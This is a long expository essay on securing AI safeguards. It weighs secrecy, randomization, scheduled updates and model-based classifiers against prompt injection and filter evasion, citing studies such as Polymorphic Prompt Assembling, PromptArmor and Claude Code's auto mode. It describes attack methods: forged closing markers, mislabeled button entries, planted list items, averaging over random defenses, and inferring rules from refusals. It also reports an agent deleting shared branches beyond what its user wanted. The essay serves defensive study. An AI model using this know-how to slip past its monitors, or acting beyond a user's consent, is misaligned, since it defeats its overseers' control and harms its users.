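Anderson's equivalence assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and alike, that people discover them at random, and that the owner fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. None of these assumptions fully holds for AI safeguards.

The banking gate has too few bugs for statistics to be useful. The one known gap in its three rules is payments to past payees. Publishing the rules could help if the bank's staff have overlooked this gap, since one outside reader could do more to reveal it than months of testing. If the staff already know about the gap and have accepted it, publication only helps attackers find it.

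A filter that judges free text has the opposite problem, because it may have countless gaps, each very rare. Anderson gives the extreme case of a system with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only one bug and finds it after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours removes about 1,000 bugs, with about a one in a thousand chance of removing the one the attacker will find. Openness therefore speeds up the attack and does almost nothing for the defense. On this argument, secrecy is most useful for safeguards that have to recognize bad content, which are also the ones that nobody can prove correct.

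That conclusion is weaker if the gaps are related, as they often are in a trained filter. A disguise that hides one harmful request may hide many others, and retraining against it may close many gaps together. Anderson's own example of related flaws shows the risk of trusting an obscure design. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years without any published attacks, but only because few people outside the industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

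Attackers also don't search at random. Anderson compares them to bandits who can gather at any one bank while the sheriff's men have to guard them all. Attackers who have the source code can pick out recently added code, where most bugs are. An attacker with a gate's code would similarly focus on whatever part interprets ordinary language.

The value of both openness and secrecy depends partly on how quickly owners can repair a safeguard. Anderson mentions research that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them. A bank can change one rule quickly, but the owner of a classifier may have to retrain it.

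Anderson wanted someone to study code that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com and Cal.diy are now such a pair, although the rewrites and missing features would make them hard to compare fairly.

### How much an attacker learns from each try

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, noticed that programmers said "there is no security through obscurity" while soldiers said "loose lips sink ships." His paper *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Disclosing a military weakness mostly helps attackers, because a commander can tell friendly forces about it privately and order them to fix it. Disclosure helps defenders more when many strangers use the same system and nobody can reach them all privately or make them install a repair.

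*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses a pit covered with leaves to explain why secrecy works better for an army than for most software. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but intruders who know where it is walk around it, and if they tell their friends, it stops nobody. The value of a hidden defense therefore depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each try, and whether they share what they learn. Attackers can probe firewalls and mass-market software easily, repeatedly and from anywhere, and can post the results online, so Swire expected secrecy to do little to protect either.

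In *Security & Obscurity*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this doesn't hold when the software runs on someone else's system, and that some programs might modify themselves. Aitel replied that Swire was using "attack" in a different sense. He wrote that researchers look for flaws in a copy that they control entirely and can always reset, so even a program that modified itself would not hinder them. They were arguing about the difference between offline search and online probing. Aitel treated web applications as a rare exception, because researchers have to test those where they run. Many AI agents are now web applications of this kind, so Swire's three questions are more useful for them than for the software Aitel had in mind.

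The table applies the questions about repetition and learning to an agent's permission rules and to the monitoring around them.

| What the owner keeps secret | Can attackers keep trying? | What does a failed try reveal? | Value of secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bank's payment rules, against planted text | Yes, by planting text for many customers | Very little | High at first, then slowly falling |
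| A shop's refund rules, against a dishonest customer in the chat | Yes, until the shop closes the account | A refusal, often with the reason | Low after a few tries |
| Rules in a program on the attacker's own computer | Without limit | Everything | Very low |
| The settings of the bank's fraud monitor | Yes | Usually nothing | High for as long as the bank doesn't give them away |

The first two rows differ because of who sees the refusal. Someone who plants text in a bill usually doesn't see it, while a customer who asks for a refund gets an answer within seconds. If the assistant explains which condition the request failed to meet, the customer learns the rule. An owner can slow this down with vague refusals, but then honest customers don't learn what they did wrong.

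Attackers have more reason to share a trick when many owners use the same rules. A trick against one bank's own rules is useless elsewhere, but if a vendor sells one rule set to a hundred banks, a single discovery can work against all of them, and one careless bank can expose the rules for the rest. In 2001, Swire's interviews suggested that attack knowledge often spread slowly, because many attackers followed a script and got stuck when one step failed. An attacker can now ask a capable AI model how to get past the failed step, so this protection has probably weakened.

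The last row of the table reflects Swire's strongest case for secrecy. An intruder can walk past a hidden camera without learning anything about it, unlike a pit, which is revealed when someone falls in. A bank might publish the rule that payments need a named recipient and still hide which patterns of failed payments alert its staff. It would have to be careful how it acts on those alerts, since an attacker who loses an account immediately after a particular action can guess what triggered the alert.

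Swire's model includes no way to measure the answers. On Adam Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that estimating how much attackers learn from an attack is often hard, and named surveillance as the one clear case. For permission rules, an owner could at least get a rough figure by hiring testers, giving them only what an outsider sees, and counting the tries they need to work out each rule.

### What secrecy can't do

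Secrecy does little for software that runs on the customer's machine. Owners could once deter most readers by shipping only the compiled program. FOSS Force (2026) describes a test in which an AI model was given Apple II machine code that had been printed in 1986 without its source code. The model reconstructed the program's logic, added comments and found a subtle bug. One old program is weak evidence about large modern ones, but it suggests that compiling will deter fewer attackers over time. A coding agent that keeps its permission rules on the user's laptop gives every user a copy, even without a leak like Claude Code's. An owner who wants to hide the rules has to run them on a server, which adds delay and doesn't work offline.

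Keeping a filter on a server doesn't fully hide it either, since outsiders can train an imitation from its answers. Tailscale's chief executive suggests that owners who can't afford the best scanners for their software go further and keep it off the public internet. An internal office assistant could work this way, leaving outsiders no live system to probe directly. But they could still plant text in the emails it reads, and the approach doesn't work for an assistant that serves the public, such as a bank's.

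Secrecy can also make owners careless. Anderson recalls security vendors that kept quiet about flaws and repaired them only when forced to, for example by television coverage. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. A bank that keeps its rules private can guard against this by paying outside testers to examine them under a confidentiality agreement. The bank gets fewer reviewers than publication might bring, but it knows who they are.

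The last limit is that a leaked secret can't be made secret again. Cal.com closed its repository, but anyone who had downloaded the old code can still search whatever parts survived the rewrites. An owner may not know that someone has made a copy. A bank can replace a leaked key with an unrelated random one, but new payment rules would have much in common with the old ones because customers still want to pay the same people. An attacker who had read the old rules would guess that payments to past payees still go through, and would try those first.

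## The case for changing or randomizing the safeguard

A stolen copy of a safeguard helps an attacker only while it matches the live system. An owner who can't prove that the safeguard has no gaps, and doesn't expect to keep it secret, can try to stop copies from matching for long. Security engineers call this a moving-target defense, a name that covers three different proposals.

An owner can update the safeguard, for example by retraining a filter every week. A vendor can give each customer a different version, so that an attacker who copies one bank's version learns little about another bank's. Or the safeguard can make a new random choice each time it runs, so that even someone with a perfect copy doesn't know what the live system will do next.

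Updating a safeguard limits how long an attacker's copy of it stays useful, and giving systems different versions limits how many of them the copy works against. Neither measure hinders an attacker who has a current copy of the right version. Fresh randomness might, because nobody can have copied a random draw that hasn't happened yet. The randomness would then serve the same purpose as a cipher's secret key, which most AI filters lack.

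### Moving a program around in memory

Operating systems have used this idea the longest. A running program keeps its code and data at numbered addresses in memory. In a common kind of break-in, the attacker sends a program more data than it has room for, and the excess overwrites the stored address where the program should continue. The program then jumps to an address the attacker chose, such as that of a built-in function for running commands. When every machine loaded a program at the same addresses, an attacker could look up the right one on a private copy and use it everywhere.

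Address space layout randomization shifts large blocks of memory by a random distance when a program starts. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) traces it to PaX, a set of security additions to Linux, in 2000, and notes that most major operating systems have since adopted some form of it. The technique fits Kerckhoffs's principle well because the program's code can be public, and the random distance is a small secret that the computer replaces each time the program starts.

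In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues showed that such a secret can be too small. On 32-bit computers, PaX could put the shared library they needed in only 65,536 places (16 random bits). They attacked the Apache web server by guessing the address of a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess usually crashed the process handling that connection, and the server replaced it with another that had the same memory layout. A right guess made the connection hang, which the attacker could see from outside. The attacker could then use that address to work out all the others in the library. The attack took 216 seconds on average.

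PaX gave another part of memory 24 random bits, and searching that part at the same speed would have taken about 15 hours. The attackers didn't need to search it, because they could target the part with less randomness.

### What constant change adds

The server could have picked a new layout after every crash. To see how much that would have helped, suppose a secret has *N* equally likely values, and each guess tells the attacker only whether it was right. If the secret stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong value. The right one is equally likely to come anywhere in the attacker's list, so the average number of tries is

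(1 + 2 + … + *N*) / *N* = (*N* + 1) / 2

If the defender draws a new value after every try, crossing off wrong values no longer helps, and each try succeeds with probability 1/*N*. Call the average number of tries *E*. The attacker has to make one try, and with probability 1 − 1/*N* it fails and leaves them exactly where they started:

*E* = 1 + (1 − 1/*N*)*E*

The solution is *E* = *N*. Constantly changing the layout therefore multiplies the attacker's work by 2*N*/(*N* + 1), which is always less than two. It would have delayed Shacham's attack by less than four minutes. Adding one random bit to the layout would have done as much, and adding eight would have multiplied the work by 256.

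But guessing is only one kind of attack. Evans and colleagues sort attacks into classes and find that constantly changing the defense helps a great deal against some classes but not at all against others. The last column of the table adds AI examples that are newer than their analysis.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What constant change adds | A counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
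| Circumvention | Uses a weakness that the randomization doesn't touch | Nothing | A payment to a past payee, which the banking gate allows however often the bank rewrites its code |
| Deputy | Gets the program to apply the secret to the attacker's own input | Nothing | Getting an agent to attach the right label itself |
| Brute force | Guesses the secret, or finds an input that works for many values of it | At most doubles the time | Text that misleads a filter under most of its random settings |
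| Probing | Gets the program to reveal the secret, then uses it | Stops the attack only if the change comes in between | Asking a model to repeat its hidden markers |
| Incremental | Learns the secret piece by piece | Can be very large | Mapping a filter's limits over thousands of queries |

The speed of change matters most against incremental attacks. Evans and colleagues take a key of four bytes, each with 256 possible values. Anyone guessing all four at once faces about four billion combinations. But if the attacker can test one byte at a time, the key falls after at most 1,024 probes. A new key wipes out whatever the attacker has learned, so the attack succeeds only if all four bytes fall between one change and the next. The chance of that within *m* probes is the number of ways to pick four probes out of *m*, divided by 256^4, for the values of *m* used here. The averages work out as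 follows:

| How often the key changes | Average number of probes needed |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 514 |
| Every 100 probes | About 110,000 |
| Every 25 probes | About 8.5 million |
| Every 4 probes | About 17 billion |

Evans and colleagues consider a change every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because a persistent attacker soon succeeds. One of their systems could change keys ten times a second while slowing programs by 14% on average. A defender can also change the key after a suspicious event, such as a crash. Since an attacker may find a probe that doesn't trigger the change, Evans and colleagues favor combining such triggers with a timer.

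Some attacks on AI filters are incremental too. The automated search that Davies and colleagues ran against two companies' filters needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and a filter that changed every few thousand queries might have disrupted it. But changing the filter would work only if it made what the attacker had learned useless. A new memory layout is unrelated to the old one, whereas a filter retrained on mostly the same examples probably keeps many of the same gaps.

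A similar calculation gives a rough test for scheduled updates. Suppose the safeguard is updated every *D* days, and an attacker gets each new version at once, needs *S* days to find an input that passes, and can use that input until the next update. The system is exposed for a share 1 − *S*/*D* of the time. If the search takes two days, monthly updates leave the system exposed for 93% of the time, weekly updates for 71%, and daily updates not at all. If better tools cut the search to an hour, even daily updates leave it exposed for 96% of the time. These figures optimistically assume that every update closes the gap the attacker has found.

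### Versions that differ from one owner to the next

Separate versions protect their owners only if the versions have different weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers can often guess how a detector prepares a file before classifying it, because few methods are common. An attack built on one model then works on others. The paper proposes encrypting each file's bytes with a secret key before the classifier reads them. A different key gives the classifier completely different input, so attackers should learn little about one classifier from a copy trained under a different key. The owner can replace a leaked key, although that presumably means retraining the classifier.

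Safeguards on a language model are harder to change or randomize. Encryption destroys the meaning that a text filter has to judge, and two banks can't have very different payment rules when their customers want to do the same things.

Evans and colleagues also describe a way to use different versions without keeping anything secret. The defender runs two copies of a program in parallel on the same input, one using only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. An attack that depends on a particular address can't work in both, even if the attacker knows about the design, and the difference in behavior raises an alarm. An AI owner could similarly run two filters and block whatever either one rejects, but nobody has a comparable guarantee that two text filters will never miss the same input. An attacker with copies of both could search for an input that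 passes both.

When a safeguard has several layers of randomness, the number of tries an attacker needs either adds or multiplies across the layers, depending on what a failed try reveals. If there are two secrets with 1,000 possible values each, an attacker who learns only that something was wrong has a million combinations to search, while one who can test each secret separately needs at most 2,000 tries. This is another reason for an assistant to keep its refusals vague.

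### Random markers in a prompt

When an agent summarizes a customer's text, its software usually pastes the text into a larger prompt between two markers, with an instruction to ignore any commands between them. An attacker who knows the closing marker can include it in the text, so that the text after the marker seems to come from the agent's owner. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) describes Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, which is meant to prevent this by picking a pair of markers at random from a list for each request.

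They assume that an attacker may have the whole list but can't tell which of its *n* pairs the software will pick. A correct guess, with probability 1/*n*, defeats the defense. A wrong guess sometimes succeeds as well, because the model may follow a planted instruction in spite of the markers. If *P* is the average probability of that, each try succeeds with probability

1/*n* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)*P*

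With 100 pairs and a *P* of 5%, this comes to 1% + 4.95% = 5.95%. An attacker who has never seen the list loses the first term and succeeds 4.95% of the time, so in this example publishing the list would raise the attacker's success rate by only one percentage point.

A longer list shrinks the formula's first term toward zero, but the total never falls below *P*. Over 50 independent tries, an attacker facing 100 pairs succeeds at least once about 95% of the time, and an endless list would reduce that only to 92%. The owner gains much more by lowering *P*. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, with 1,000 pairs and a *P* of 1%, the chance over 50 tries drops to about 42%.

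To get a low *P*, they had a language model produce variations on the best markers, kept the ones that resisted attack, and repeated the process until they had 84 good pairs. They then tried 1,200 attack texts of 12 known kinds, five times each, on an agent that summarizes text. The attack success rate was 1.8% on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3. All four models are now old, and Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Randomness also may not be the main reason for these results. In one of their tests, the attack success rate ranged from 21% to 95% when they used the same list of markers and changed only the wording of the instruction around them.

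An average over many attack texts can also hide one that nearly always works. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, retested the defense on the same Llama model. One newer text, which disguised its instruction with odd spelling and conveyed urgency, succeeded in 88 of 100 tries. When they replaced the list with a new pair of markers generated for every request, the same text succeeded in 38 of 100. At that rate, at least one of ten independent tries would still succeed 99% of the time. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new markers made no statistically significant difference (38 successes instead of 45).

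The attack texts were fixed in advance, and this one doesn't seem to have relied on guessing markers, so the improvement on Llama may come from how the new markers look rather than from their unpredictability. The fresh markers did make leaks less useful. Under both schemes, the model repeated its markers whenever an attack text contained an instruction to do so. A leaked marker from a list remains valid for later requests, but a fresh one is already out of date, so constantly changing the markers defeats this kind of probing attack.

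Neither test meets the standard of Nasr and colleagues, who want attackers to adapt to the defense with no artificial limit on computing power, and want human attackers included.

Randomness works much better when an attack has to reproduce an exact value. Many web agents number the buttons and links on a page, and the model uses those numbers to choose what to click. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes planted text that looks like the entry for a harmless button but has the number of a different one, such as "Buy Now". The attack worked on three real agents that number items in order but failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives items random labels.

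In tests with web pages on six models, the attack succeeded in 33% to 100% of cases when the numbered labels were predictable. It never succeeded against random labels unless the attacker had the right one, in which case it succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. The label therefore works like a key, and six random letters and digits allow about two billion values, which is enough to make the key useful.

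The same idea did less well in a broader test of an agent built on GPT-5.2. Random field names reduced the attack success rate from 49% to 29%, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. The attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent read as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account's history. The agent included the item in its total even though the label was wrong. Evans and colleagues would call this circumvention. Longer labels wouldn't prevent it, but ordinary code that added up the bank's own records would have avoided the mistake.

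### Attacking the average

Image researchers studied random defenses for years before anyone used them to protect AI agents. They wanted to defend against adversarial examples, which are images altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker with a copy of the classifier calculates how to change each pixel to make the wrong label more likely, changes the pixels slightly, and repeats. If the system randomly resizes or shifts every image before classifying it, changes tuned to one version may fail on the next.

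Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found a general way around this, called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for an image *x′*, close to the original, that maximizes

E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*))]

Here *y* is the label the attacker wants, *t* is a random transformation such as a rotation, and E means the average over all the transformations the system might apply. At each step the attacker samples a batch of transformations on the private copy, finds the best direction to change the input for each one, and changes the input in the average direction. The team used the method to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints.

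In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the method against defenses, including one that changed each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that an attack over many more of the random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cut the accuracy to zero by averaging over those choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. Their search on a private copy therefore found inputs that were almost certain to work on a system that makes a new random choice each time.

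A random defense is vulnerable to this because its average behavior is fixed. If *T*(*x*) is the randomly altered input and *f* is the classifier, then the average output

*F*(*x*) = E[*f*(*T*(*x*))]

is a deterministic function of *x*. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test of a random defense has to target *F*, using enough random draws to estimate it well. Weaker tests can mislead. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that noise often protects a classifier only by confusing standard search methods, and that a popular checklist for detecting this problem can miss it.

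Randomness can still help in some cases. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reports that random choices during both training and use made spam filters and intrusion detectors harder to evade. However, one of its motivating examples is a spammer who has to guess which features a filter looks at. That spammer is much weaker than one who has a copy of the filter and can average over its random choices. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defenses rarely benefit from randomness unless they use it in a principled way.

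Randomized smoothing is one principled use of randomness. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, a mathematical certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size would alter the result. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether the noise has to be random. They used the same noise patterns for every image and found that, with about five or more copies, this fixed version resisted attack as well as the random one. The protection came from the vote among noisy copies, which doesn't require unpredictability.

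The result was less clear for a defense that adds noise to an image and then has another model clean it up. Under attack, the classifier was right on 67% of images with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with random noise. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and three patterns were enough to match the random version. None of this carries over directly to prompt injection, because the certificate covers small changes to an image, while an attacker who plants text can rewrite all of that text.

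Lucas and colleagues also point out that fresh randomness helps an attacker who resends the same input, because each try is a new chance of success, while a fixed filter gives the same result every time. They call this the nag factor, after the way children keep asking for something.

The choice between fixed and fresh randomness depends partly on whether attackers have a copy of the filter. Suppose each of 1,000 harmful inputs gets past a filter on 1% of its random draws. If the owner fixes one draw, about ten of the inputs will always pass and the rest will always be blocked. An attacker without a copy has to find one of the ten by probing the live system, but an attacker who has copied the filter and its fixed draw can find one offline and succeed on the first live try.

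If the safeguard makes a fresh random draw on each try, an attacker can't use a copy to find an input that is certain to pass, but each of the 1,000 inputs will eventually pass if tried enough times. Fresh randomness is therefore most useful against attackers with copies when the owner also watches for failed tries. An attacker who uses expectation over transformation may find an input that passes far more than 1% of the time.

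### A proof that updating never ends?

A theoretical argument for continual updates comes from Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns how long a computer program has to be to print a given string of text. A short program can print a million zeros, but most strings need a program about as long as themselves. The proof has five steps:

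1. A policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words.
2. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, so infinitely many of the blocked prompts need a longer program to print them.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about one particular prompt, *x*.
4. Then a program could go through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stop at the first such proof, and print *x*. It would have to contain the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of it would have a fixed length.
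5. When *n* is large, this program is much shorter than *n* bits and yet prints *x*, which is a contradiction. So the checker can't prove the statement about any prompt.

Chaitin's theorem is sound, but the statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, and nothing in the proof connects that length to harm. A filter can block a prompt without knowing how long a program must be to print it. In the first step, Vassilev defines the set as the prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks, so none of them gets past the policy. The program in the fourth step also needs a finite test for membership of that set. If the set is supposed to contain every harmful prompt, the proof assumes the perfect filter that it is meant to rule out.

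Two counterexamples confirm that the conclusion doesn't follow. A safeguard that refuses every prompt is a finite rule, and no prompt gets past it. It would be useless, but the theorem doesn't require a safeguard to be useful. A service that accepts only requests from a menu of 50 safe ones is just as robust, and it could be useful to some businesses.

Vassilev offers another version of the theorem for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a table with the right answer for each would be a perfect safeguard. The table would be too large to build, but nothing Gödel proved rules it out.

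The conclusion may still be true of filters that must judge free text and let most of it through. The better evidence for it is practical. Vassilev describes how attackers hide their intent in poetry, role-play, extreme politeness or gradual changes of subject. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks beat most of the published defenses they tested.

Even a correct proof that a dangerous prompt exists wouldn't mean that an attacker could find it. Vassilev acknowledges that the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding one. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he describes the goal as making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. The theorem doesn't distinguish between a gap that takes centuries to find, which is harmless in practice, and one that takes an afternoon.

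Vassilev also counts controls on actions, such as approval steps and policy engines, among the guardrails the theorem covers. This is doubtful, because such controls, like the banking gate's rule against paying strangers, need not judge prompts. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested a system with both a text defense and a limit on actions. The text defense stopped 94% of a fixed set of planted instructions. Adaptive attackers, driven by another language model, failed in all 12 attempts to authorize an action. Twelve attempts are not many, but the limit on actions also held in a check of every possible case.

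*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) concerns a limit that applies more directly to gates on AI agents. A gate can still be secure if it refuses every program it can't certify, but it will also refuse some harmless ones.

Vassilev's practical advice for text filters is reasonable with or without the theorem. Red teams should keep looking for new attack prompts, owners should keep hardening their guardrails against them, and organizations should plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The value of each update depends on how quickly it arrives and how much it changes the guardrail. If the owner only adds one known prompt to a block list, an attacker can reword the prompt.

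Frequent updates are less attractive for limits on an AI's actions. A bank that has checked all 40 combinations of its gate's rules has to check them again after every change. Anderson also observed that most bugs are in recently added code, and this applies to safeguards too.

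## The case for keeping a model in the loop

A rule set covers only the situations that somebody thought of, however often its owner updates it. Supporters of the fourth view want a language model to judge actions while the system runs, because a model can check whether an action fits a request that nobody anticipated. The model usually runs on a provider's server, where an attacker can't copy it and the provider can watch for people testing it.

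Few supporters of keeping a model in the loop want to give up rules altogether. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, combines rules with a model. Anthropic launched it on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

### Judging what the user asked for

Claude Code runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it originally asked the user to approve each risky one. In auto mode, another model makes most of those decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three steps. First, fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions covered by any narrow permissions the user has written. Second, edits to files inside the project are allowed because programmers can easily review them. Third, everything else, including shell commands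 and web requests, goes to a classifier, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model with written instructions.

The classifier's instructions tell it to "evaluate the real-world impact of an action, rather than just the surface text". A filter that looks for a forbidden command will miss it if the agent writes it into a file and then runs the file. The classifier is supposed to judge what the file would do.

It also has to judge whether the user consented to an action. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A fixed rule can forbid or allow such deletions, but it can't determine whether this user wanted one. The banking gate has the same problem when it searches a customer's messages for verbs such as "update". Anthropic's classifier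 treats "can we fix this?" as a question that authorizes nothing, whereas a search for "fix" would count it as a request.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument more generally in *From Shield to Target*, although they are mainly interested in attacking such guardrails. They write that the danger often comes from the combination of outside text, the user's goal, the agent's memory and its next action, so no single forbidden word or command reveals it.

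Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker would plant instructions. A separate detector on Anthropic's servers scans that content and warns the agent about anything suspicious. A successful injection therefore has to get past the detector, take over the agent, and produce an action that looks like what the user wanted when judged by the classifier, which never receives the planted text.

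### How good the judgments are

In a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. This is good evidence that a model catches more dangerous commands than a bored person approving prompts on someone else's project, but the study doesn't compare the model with a well-written set of rules.

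Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier let 17% of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. These were errors in judging consent, which is one of the main reasons for using a model. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

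Outside testers also attacked auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. It missed 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting. Trajectory Labs then ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier accounts for only part of this result, since an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without such a check. A reviewer made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. However, the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to either reviewer.

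Anthropic has since made parts of auto mode more rule-like. The classifier now has a category of actions it should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, and the software checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### A judge that attackers can't take home

Users can print the classifier's full list of default rules, but they can't run the classifier without Anthropic. Even someone with Claude Code's leaked source code would lack the model that makes the decisions. An attacker rehearsing against the real classifier has to do it online, sending every attempt to Anthropic's servers. Claude Code also stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the company can temporarily turn auto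 mode off from its servers, so it could respond to a serious bypass everywhere at once.

A provider that sees one account making many suspicious attempts can close it. This works best against people who misuse a model directly. When an attacker plants text for a victim's model to read, the suspicious activity appears on the victim's account, and closing that account would punish the wrong person. The provider can only catch this kind of attacker while they test the attack on their own account.

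The provider can also mislead people who probe its safeguards. They learn less from each attempt if they can't tell failure from progress. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense in which four cooperating model-based agents delay a suspected attacker, give vague but encouraging answers, and study the conversation to adjust their tactics. It cut the success rate of attacks that build up over several messages by an average of 69% compared with existing defenses, though the models tested are now old. It also made attackers spend more time and computing power.

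### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most favorable evidence for using a model to recognize planted instructions. Before an agent reads any outside text, PromptArmor has a second model check whether the text contains a planted instruction. If it does, the second model copies out the instruction, ordinary code deletes the matching words, and the agent continues with what is left. The second model can be any capable general-purpose model and needs no special training.

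In a test on the 629 attack cases in AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, injections succeeded in 54.5% of cases without a defense and in none when GPT-4.1 also served as the guard. The guard missed 0.13% of the contaminated texts and raised a false alarm on 0.56% of the clean ones. With the guard, the agent completed 72% of its users' tasks under attack, up from 64% without it. So a model that attackers could hijack more than half the time was very good at spotting the same attacks when that was its only job.

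The guard's accuracy depends heavily on the model it uses. A 0.6-billion-parameter model flagged 63% of clean texts, while a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no mistakes. Shi and colleagues count this as an advantage because the defense should improve as better models come out, without anyone rewriting it.

An adaptive test of PromptArmor used AgentVigil, a program that writes attack texts, keeps the most successful ones and varies them. AgentVigil ran against agents protected by PromptArmor. The five best texts it produced succeeded in only 0.34% of cases against protected agents, compared with 37% against unprotected ones.

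That is a strong result against one automated attacker on one benchmark. The test included no human attackers and no attacks that use a model's internal numbers to guide the search, so it falls short of the standard Nasr and colleagues set after beating most of the 12 defenses they attacked. Shi and colleagues also turned sampling off in the guard, so the result is evidence that a model's judgment helps, but not that its randomness does.

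### Where a model's randomness comes from

A live model is appealing partly because it normally samples its words, so attackers can't be sure what it will do. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the sampling is. The software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model given a harmful request has a 90% chance of starting to refuse and a 10% chance of starting to comply. At a temperature of 1, the software uses those probabilities as they are. At 0.5, the chance of complying falls to 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1.2%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model should always start to refuse.

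In practice, hosted models can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation matters: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. In 1,000 runs of the same question at temperature zero, a large open model gave 80 different answers. After the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

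Variation from batching rarely changes a safety decision. *MarginGate* (2026), a study of three small models, finds that changing the batch size alters between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, checked apparent changes by hand and estimated that batching altered the model's behavior in about 0.16% of cases.

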